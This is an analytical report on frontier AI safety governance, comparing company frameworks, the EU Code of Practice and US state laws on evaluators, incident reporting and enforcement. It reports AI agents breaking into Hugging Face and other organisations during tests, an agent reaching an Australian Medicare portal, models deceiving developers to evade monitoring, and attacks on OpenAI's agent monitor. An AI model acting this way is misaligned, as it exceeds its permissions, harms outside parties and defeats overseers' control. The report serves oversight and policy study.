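Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and one set wasn't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy relaxed two requirements that the company had just missed, though both changes may have been sensible. It extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, which the company said its methods couldn't reliably measure.

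Some commitments have gone better. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic keeps a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outsiders paid through its bug bounties to find such flaws, but it set the goal and graded the result itself.

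External checks increased in the autumn of 2026. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on misaligned models and on automated research. Anthropic's policy requires external review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. METR also described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that no one could have discovered by reading OpenAI's framework.

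### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same in response. The White House accord, which both companies signed later that month, is less specific about access.

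Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets evaluators see its safety evidence and publish their conclusions because it can't publish everything itself without helping attackers or competitors. Six employees of METR, the first of these evaluators, received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture.

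Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

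OpenAI's programme started a month later with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked much like contract work.

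He also concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge, and the details support him. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms give employees good reason to hesitate before warning the assessors about a manager.

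OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also made a concession on publication. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions limit its conclusions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord sets a looser standard, which OpenAI has probably met.

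*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) identified a weakness in even Anthropic's more generous terms before the access began. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's selection criteria rule out evaluators with equity in the company, and freedom to publish makes it harder to hide a bad finding. But Anthropic can still remove evaluators for writing a critical report, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

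## How far do the laws and the company frameworks already agree?

OpenAI uses one compliance framework for both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, so the two must have a lot in common. The overlap is mostly in procedure. Nearly every text calls for developers to write a safety framework, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. The texts differ on which models and risks this work must cover and how good it must be. A developer can usually handle these differences by following the stricter rule. There is no clear case in which obeying either the Code or California's law means breaking the other.

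### Two comparisons of the texts

The CSIS study of nine frontier AI instruments is the broadest comparison, with analysis up to June 2026. Six are state bills: California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed. The others are the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS compared the duties in each text, the companies and models it covers, and the risks and harms it addresses.

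All nine texts include duties to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. Only Anthropic's proposal leaves out security measures, an omission CSIS found surprising, and only RAISE and the Seoul commitments leave out whistleblower protection. CSIS concludes that the texts agree on how to govern a model but much less on what to govern. SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, while most of the others cover only developers and, in some cases, their auditors. All the US bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

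The study counts headings, so it can overstate agreement. For example, it lists publication of the framework as common to all nine texts. But according to METR, signatories of the Code have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Several of the state bills also share wording, so the nine texts aren't independent. And the study includes no framework that a company operates under. Anthropic's proposal was advice to legislators, so its resemblance to the laws may only show that legislators took the advice.

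For company practice, CSIS relies on a 2025 report by researchers at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They compared several published company frameworks with the Code's safety measures and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. They concluded that the emerging rules are meaningfully coherent across the world.

A mapping of this sort can show that companies had already written about the topics in the Code, but not that they wrote enough or do what they wrote. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the content of twelve company frameworks the same year and gave none more than 35%. Both results can be right, because a framework can have a paragraph on every topic and still be weak. The Oxford report also predates Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

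### Element by element

Laws and company frameworks can both call for risk assessment yet differ widely in what they require. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories of the Code recognise that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. For testing, METR explains that evaluators should have enough staff and computing power, and that the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release. Where security allows, they may also need access to the model's internal workings and to a version with few safeguards.

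A company whose framework promised only a short multiple-choice biology test could comply fully with SB 53 and still fall far short of the Code's requirements.

External evaluation can also mean different things. Evaluators under the Code test the model, while the Illinois auditor will check the company's procedures, so one report could not meet both requirements.

The table below compares the Code, SB 53 and a typical company framework. No single company's framework is typical, so the company column combines the voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A conflict means that obeying one rule breaks another.

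| Element | EU Code | SB 53 | Typical company framework | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight | Biological and chemical weapons, usually automated AI research, often cyberattacks, sometimes manipulation | Agreement on weapons; otherwise a difference in strictness |
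| Threshold of harm | Significant impact, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Varies; OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Difference in strictness |
| Risk acceptance | Company sets the criteria and may not go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable | Company describes its thresholds and safeguards; no ban on release | Company sets the levels and its leaders decide | Agreement on who draws the line; difference in strictness on what follows |
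| External evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Mostly the company's choice | Difference in strictness |
| Security | Must at least stop insiders and non-state outsiders | Company describes and follows its own practices for unreleased weights | Stronger controls for more capable models | Difference in strictness |
| Internal use | Covers development of models that reach the market; unclear for models that never do | Framework must cover it; confidential summaries to the state | Extra review or reporting for some in-house models | Difference in strictness |
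| Publication | Full documents to the AI Office; public summary only if needed | Public framework and transparency report, with redactions | Public framework and usually a system card | Difference in strictness |

The Code is stricter than California's law on the first five elements but less strict on internal use and publication. A developer that did only what the Code requires could therefore still break California's law by not publishing its framework. Following the strictest rule is good advice for each element separately, because no jurisdiction has the strictest rule for all of them.

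In the row on harm, OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. If OpenAI used its own threshold for its legal duties in the state, it would leave out risks that the law covers, which may be one reason it keeps a separate compliance document.

The difference over risk acceptance has the largest practical effect. Under the Code's first commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the framework's purpose is to ensure that systemic risks "are acceptable". California's law has no acceptability test. An earlier version of RAISE would have required developers to hold back high-risk models, according to CSIS, but New York removed the provision before the law was final.

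CSIS illustrates the gap with Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations in April 2026 because it could find security flaws. No authority could have forced Anthropic to limit access, and another company might have released the model widely. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model on the EU market, but California still can't.

### Looking for a true conflict

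A developer can meet both the EU and California rules on publication and confidentiality by sending the AI Office a detailed version of its safety documents and publishing a shorter one. The AI Office wants details that a company has reason to keep from the public, but California requires only summaries and allows redactions. The Code requires little publication and doesn't forbid more.

California's rule on internal use doesn't create a conflict either. A California Legislature analysis records that the bill first required developers to publish their assessments of these risks, and was later changed to require confidential summaries instead. The confidentiality applies only to the state's copy, so a developer can still publish the same material or give it to the AI Office.

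The redaction clause has a small gap. SB 53 allows a developer to redact information "to comply with any federal or state law", and the New York and Illinois laws have the same wording, but none of them mentions foreign law. If a foreign government ordered a developer to keep secret something that California required it to publish, the developer would have to argue that another ground for redaction applied, such as public safety. Nothing in the Code creates this conflict today.

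A company that uses separate documents risks contradicting itself. Suppose it tells the AI Office that it is very unsure whether its safeguards work, but expresses confidence in its public report in California. It may have broken California's ban on materially misleading statements, even though its duties didn't conflict. It would be safer to write the long report first and take the public summary from it.

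The closest thing to a true conflict comes from outside the safety laws. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The AI Office can demand access to a model through its API in order to evaluate it, and the office's evaluators are presumably mostly European. If the Commission demanded access to a model covered by such a directive, the developer might have to disobey either the US or the EU.

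This conflict is possible, but no actual dispute is known. Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a model enters the EU market, and a ban on foreign users would tend to keep it out, so the problem would mainly arise with a model that Europeans were already using. The US government could also exempt EU officials from the ban. Still, neither greater care by a company nor agreement on safety frameworks would resolve the conflict.

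### Four models under four laws

Agreement about duties matters only to developers the laws cover. The next table applies the EU, California, New York and Illinois rules to four invented cases. In each case, the model is the largest its developer has trained, the developer offers it in all four jurisdictions, and all the state duties are assumed to be in effect, which won't be true until 2028.

| Training compute and annual revenue | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
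|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion | Full safety duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | None | None | None |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $200 million | Full safety duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Basic duties, but no civil penalty | Basic duties, but no civil penalty | Basic duties, but no civil penalty |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion | Full safety duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Full duties | Full duties and a disclosure statement | Full duties, a disclosure statement and an annual audit |
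| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, any revenue | Documentation and copyright duties; full safety duties if the Commission designates the model | None | None | None |

The company with $2 billion in revenue escapes the state laws because of its model's size. It could still come under them later, because all three laws add the compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. To reach the state threshold, it would need this much more:

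10^26 − 3 × 10^25 = 7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice what the original training took. Heavy reinforcement learning could reach that amount, so the company should keep counting after the first training run ends.

CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked around fifteen models between the two thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above the higher one. On those figures, the EU's presumption covers about six times as many models as the state thresholds. The count is rough, and Epoch's list of the largest models is probably incomplete because it includes none from Anthropic or Google.

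The rules differ most for the $200 million company. Under EU law it has the same safety duties as a company 25 times its size, and faces a maximum fine of €15 million, more than 7% of its revenue. In the three states it has only basic duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, and faces no civil penalty if it breaks them. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers above the revenue threshold, but developers below it also have these basic duties.

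Every regime applies to the $5 billion company at once. The New York and Illinois laws both state that their duties are cumulative with those under other laws, so complying with another law doesn't excuse the company from either. A fine in the EU could reach $150 million, far more than the states can impose for a single violation. This company gains the most from alignment, and the US rules it faces already agree a good deal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers operate in those states and nationwide.

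The smallest model, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, falls just short of the EU presumption, but the Commission could still designate it if, for example, it matched much larger models on benchmarks and thousands of businesses used it. No state official can do the same. According to CSIS, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required California's Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if smaller developers began to pose substantial catastrophic risk, though the legislature would still have had to act.

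New York also tried to regulate small, capable models. An earlier version of RAISE covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the output of a larger one, if the training compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the cheap and capable DeepSeek-R1 prompted this provision. The final law dropped it, perhaps sensibly, since developers may find other ways to make small models powerful. CSIS suggests that US lawmakers instead consider a power to designate models, like the EU's.

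### Why the texts look alike

The state laws agree mainly because their drafters copied text. California's SB 53 opens with a legislative finding that the state is leading the world in AI innovation "through companies large and small" and its universities. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, opens with the same finding about New York.

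MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York also dropped a test that would have limited its law to models costing more than $100 million to train, so that the law's scope would match California's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, and CSIS reports that key state lawmakers did coordinate.

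California took much of its approach in SB 53 from the companies. Its legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", so it is unsurprising when a company's framework matches the law.

The states also reached agreement by removing what companies disliked. The California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of an earlier draft, describes a requirement for annual third-party audits from 2030, which the final law lacks. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", with New York and Massachusetts moving towards a text that industry could accept. The effect has limits, since Illinois kept its audit requirement.

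CSIS attributes the resemblance between the US laws and the EU's Code to "coevolution", in which the same people and organisations worked on several texts at once. Copying can't explain it, because the wording is quite different. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some funded by the same donors. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on nearly all the texts.

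This history makes the agreement weaker evidence that the measures work, because a fairly small group carried the same ideas from one draft to the next. Agreement would be strong evidence if separate groups of experts had each arrived at safety frameworks. CSIS calls the result the minimum that everyone involved could accept and notes that voices from the Global South were absent.

The rival explanation is the "Brussels effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may apply an EU rule everywhere because one process is cheaper than two, and other governments may copy the rule. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the standard example. Haley Fine, a privacy lawyer, suggests in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that California has "followed suit" again with SB 53, although she finds few similarities beyond the general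 idea. She partly compares SB 53 with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which makes the laws look further apart than they are.

The Brussels effect does not explain the US laws very convincingly. If California had copied the EU, SB 53 would probably have a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a rule on manipulation, but it has neither. Its threshold follows President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark when negotiating the AI Act, according to CSIS. SB 1047 went further than anything those negotiators had seriously considered. The sponsors of SB 53 also introduced it in January 2025, six months before the final Code appeared.

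The case is better for what companies do. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as they did with the GDPR. CSET thought the Code might shape expectations worldwide. OpenAI's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, which no US state law requires, most likely because of the Code.

At least one state legislator has also tried to bring EU rules into US law directly. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have limited developers' liability for critical harms if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have met those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. SB 315, which Illinois did enact, lets developers rely on federal rules but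 no others.

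## What must a developer report when one incident falls under several laws?

After an incident, a developer may have only two or three days to work out which authorities to tell, whereas it can take months over a safety framework that suits every authority. EU law and the US state laws also differ on which incidents a developer must report. These are called "serious incidents" in EU law and "critical safety incidents" in the state laws.

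### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets four deadlines for them, which METR lists by type of harm. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, has one list of reporting triggers and one main deadline. New York and Illinois copied the list but shortened the deadline.

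| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Triggers and main deadline | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days. Serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days. Death: 10 days. Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment: 15 days | Any of four triggers: 15 days | Same triggers: 72 hours | Same triggers: 72 hours |
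| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Clock starts when the company | Learns that its model was involved | Discovers the incident | Determines that one has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient of the main report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
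| Follow-up | At least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The four triggers in the state laws are:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
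- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone or anything has come to harm.

The Illinois Act, as the Illinois General Assembly published it, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. METR also gives 72 hours, but CSIS gives 15 days, the same as California's deadline. CSIS's analysis ran only to June 2026, before the governor signed the bill, so it may describe an earlier draft.

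The 24-hour notice in the state laws goes to a different recipient. The developer must tell whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, rather than the office that collects incident reports. In Illinois, at least, the developer appears to owe the 72-hour report as well. The 24-hour rule also applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer lost control of a model that was endangering lives but hadn't yet hurt anyone, the rule might not apply unless the model had also deceived the developer. (Any sensible company would call the police anyway.)

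The states require a report to include little more than the date, why the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The EU expects far more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory of the Code must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause. It must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them.

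### Which events count where

The next table applies the definitions to four invented events. It assumes that all the laws are in force and cover the model, and that the company has signed the Code. The answers are legal inferences from the texts.

| Event | EU | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights; nobody is hurt | Reportable within 5 days | Not reportable |
| An agent permanently disables part of a power grid, causing $200 million in damage; nobody is hurt | Reportable within 2 days | Not reportable, unless the agent deceived its developer |
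| A model at work inside the company deceives the staff who monitor it; no harm follows | Probably not reportable as an incident | Reportable if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A developer loses control of a model and one person dies | Reportable within 10 days | Reportable |

The EU list is longer, but it omits some incidents that the state laws cover. A company that reported only what the Code requires could leave out the deception case, which safety researchers would perhaps most want to hear about early. The state laws would not require a report on the theft of a frontier model's weights until somebody was injured, and by then the weights could have been copied many times.

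The EU's definitions are also less settled than the table suggests. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, but the Code adds them. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it must report the theft of its weights only if the theft causes one of the harms in the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* counts the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open, so even signatories have some room to decide what "serious" means.

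### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the American development platform Hugging Face during a test. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. The conclusions below are inferences from the legal texts and the public facts, not the findings of any authority.

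Under the EU's Code, the incident was probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI called it unprecedented, so the company would have trouble arguing that it wasn't serious. The Code's main example of a breach is the theft of a provider's own model weights. But reports under the Code must cover the affected parties and the model's involvement, so an attack by a model on another company's systems seems to fit.

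OpenAI would have two better arguments. The agents were running on models still in testing, which the Act may not cover until their release. The victim was also American, and the Act addresses risks at EU level. The second argument would be weaker if the incident affected European customers' data or models, which is quite possible because developers worldwide use the platform.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune. If the five-day deadline ran from that finding, OpenAI's first report to the AI Office would have been due on 25 July. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for missing that deadline, but it gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, before the first four-weekly update would have been due on 22 August.

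The result is different under California's SB 53. The public facts rule out three of its four reporting triggers, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and there is no sign of $1 billion in property damage. Even if OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only when it causes death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, since a test of hacking skill is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. An agent that attacks a real company without permission also arguably shows a higher catastrophic risk, because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. But the deception has to be aimed at OpenAI itself. Agents that broke out of a badly secured test would not meet that condition, while agents that hid their activity from OpenAI's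 monitors might. So the break-in was probably not reportable in California unless OpenAI had evidence that its agents had deceived it. If it had such evidence on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. (All this assumes that at least one of the models exceeded 10^26 FLOP.)

New York and Illinois had no reporting duty in force at the time.

### The same case in February 2027

Now suppose that the same events happen in February 2027, with Hugging Face's disclosure on the 16th and OpenAI's finding on the 20th. The New York and Illinois laws are in force, but they use California's triggers, so the break-in still isn't reportable in any of the three states without deception. If the agents did deceive OpenAI, and the EU's rules also apply, the company has these deadlines:

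| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Reports to New York's office and to two Illinois authorities |
| 25 February | First report to the AI Office |
| 7 March | Report to California |
| 25 March | First update to the AI Office, if the incident is unresolved |

20 February 2027 is a Saturday, so the 72 hours would include most of a weekend. They could also have started earlier. In New York and Illinois, they start once the developer has learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If OpenAI's logs already pointed to its agents when Hugging Face disclosed the incident on the 16th, the states could argue that the reports were due on the 19th. Under the New York State Senate's text, the 72 hours also start from the developer's own "determination", and the text doesn't specify which starting point applies if the two differ. A developer would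 be wise to assume the earlier one, since the later one would let it delay its report by delaying its conclusion.

California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so that argument is harder to make there. South Korea could add a sixth recipient, with a 24-hour deadline, if its ministry adopts the draft rules and decides that the models meet the law's other conditions.

The later date would make the biggest difference in the EU, where the Commission could investigate from the first day and could fine a provider that failed to report.

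### What the companies told the authorities

The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. State officials may pass the reports to the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even those copies may omit material that a company calls a trade secret. The state's annual reports on incidents, which start in 2027, will be anonymised, although there are so few frontier developers that some readers may be able to guess which ones are involved. New York's annual reports start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

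OpenAI published a technical account in August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public learned a good deal from both disclosures, but a public statement doesn't replace a report to the AI Office, and neither disclosure shows what the company had told regulators by then.

Uuk, relaying a report by the news site Rapporteur, writes that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission could have answered the first two questions from a full set of incident reports. This suggests that either the companies had not reported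 everything, perhaps because they thought some events weren't reportable, or the Commission wanted to check what they had told it.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, the Future Society and two other groups say that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents that year. If so, the argument that these were purely American events is wrong for at least some of them. The groups also object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

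None of the four sets of rules requires a company to tell a foreign government that its model has entered that government's systems. In the Australian Medicare case, an AI agent reportedly gained access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government was not told until September, at least nine weeks later. That delay is longer than any first-report deadline in the table above, but those deadlines run from the company's discovery, which may have come well after June. A developer could have met its reporting duties to the EU and California authorities without telling the Australian government, and Australia had no AI reporting law of its own.

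### What a common report form would need

The contents are the easy part of designing a common form. The first page could hold the few facts the states require, and the fuller account the EU requires could follow as the investigation progresses. All three state laws let a developer amend its report later, so an early, incomplete first page would do no harm under those laws.

Definitions are harder, but the authorities don't have to agree on a single list of triggers. A form could include every trigger from every law, and the developer would mark the ones that apply. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed something similar for AI incidents in general. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries are comparable. Related OECD work separates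 incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. The stolen weights and the deceptive model in the invented cases would be hazards until harm followed, so a form that covered only incidents would leave both out.

The OECD framework is voluntary and leaves governments to decide deadlines and who receives reports. It also covers every kind of AI system, from hiring software to driverless cars, so a version for frontier models would need extra fields, such as ones on model weights, internal use and whether the model deceived its developer.

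More triggers would mean more reports for regulators to read, and the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026, according to Soares. Developers may also hesitate to send a report that the law doesn't require. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, but a voluntary report of a near miss might not qualify. This is an inference from the exemption's wording, though a company's lawyers would probably make it too. A common form would work better if the same confidentiality applied to everything on it.

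It would also help if authorities couldn't treat a report as an admission of guilt. Under the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A developer that sends one form to five authorities needs that assurance from all of them. Otherwise, its lawyers will word the form for the authority most likely to hold it against the developer.

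A single deadline that satisfied all four sets of rules would have to be 48 hours, with 24 hours for imminent danger to life. A limit of 72 hours would be too long because the EU allows only two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But 48 hours is little time to understand how a model behaved, and a company might spend it on paperwork when it should be containing the damage. It would be more sensible to send every authority a brief alert within 48 hours and a fuller report later, on a schedule that depends on the harm. The authorities would also need to agree on when the 48 hours start, or the deadline could fall on different days in different places.

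Sharing reports securely between authorities would require changes to some laws. California and Illinois let officials pass reports to the federal government and to other bodies within the state, but their laws don't mention foreign authorities. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could include the AI Office, and the copies stay exempt from the state's public records law. Any channel for sharing reports would have to be well protected, because a report on how a model got past its safeguards could help someone else do the same. Until such a channel exists, only the developer can make sure every authority gets the same account.

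Each of the three states already lets its authority designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer can then comply with the state rule by following the federal one. New York still requires a copy of the report when it goes to the federal authorities, which keeps the state informed with little extra work for the developer. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits. No state offers this option for reports to the AI Office, even though the EU requires much more detail than the states do.

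## Does a company framework become stronger when the law enforces it?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own safety framework gives the company a stronger reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much of the framework's content the law prescribes, how likely a breach is to be discovered, and how severe the penalty is. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that frameworks have come to cover more under legal pressure, while their commitments have not become much firmer.

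### The argument for enforcement

When a safety promise delays a profitable model, a company that keeps it loses ground to rivals that made no such promise. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argues that voluntary rules therefore favour less scrupulous developers, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on a test of dishonest answers, a week after promising to keep that rate below half. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

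Publishing a framework lets outsiders check whether the company follows it. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that compares companies' safety policies with their conduct. In February 2026, within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behaviour in models with a "High" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI had given the model that rating, but the watchdog saw no sign that the company had put the safeguards in place.

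Without a law, a developer that broke its own framework would face only embarrassment. SB 53 also lets California seek a fine. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. A developer can still abandon a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification.

OpenAI denied any breach and called its own wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would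 neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty is publicly known.

A breach is hard to prove when the accused company wrote the rule. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what a company does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. California meets part of the first and the third, but OpenAI did not have to explain its reading of the framework to any state body before release. The EU's Code of Practice meets all three on paper, since the AI Office receives the company's reasoning, can question it and can impose fines under the AI Act.

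### Why a company might promise less

SB 53 makes a developer liable for breaking the promises in its framework, so each additional promise adds legal risk. The developer's lawyers may therefore suggest softer wording at the next revision.

A company can also keep its ambitious promises but move them to a document that the law doesn't enforce. This is easy for companies with separate compliance documents, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from legal requirements. Both accounts could be true, since a company may sincerely want to try out ideas without legal risk, even though the state then can't enforce them.

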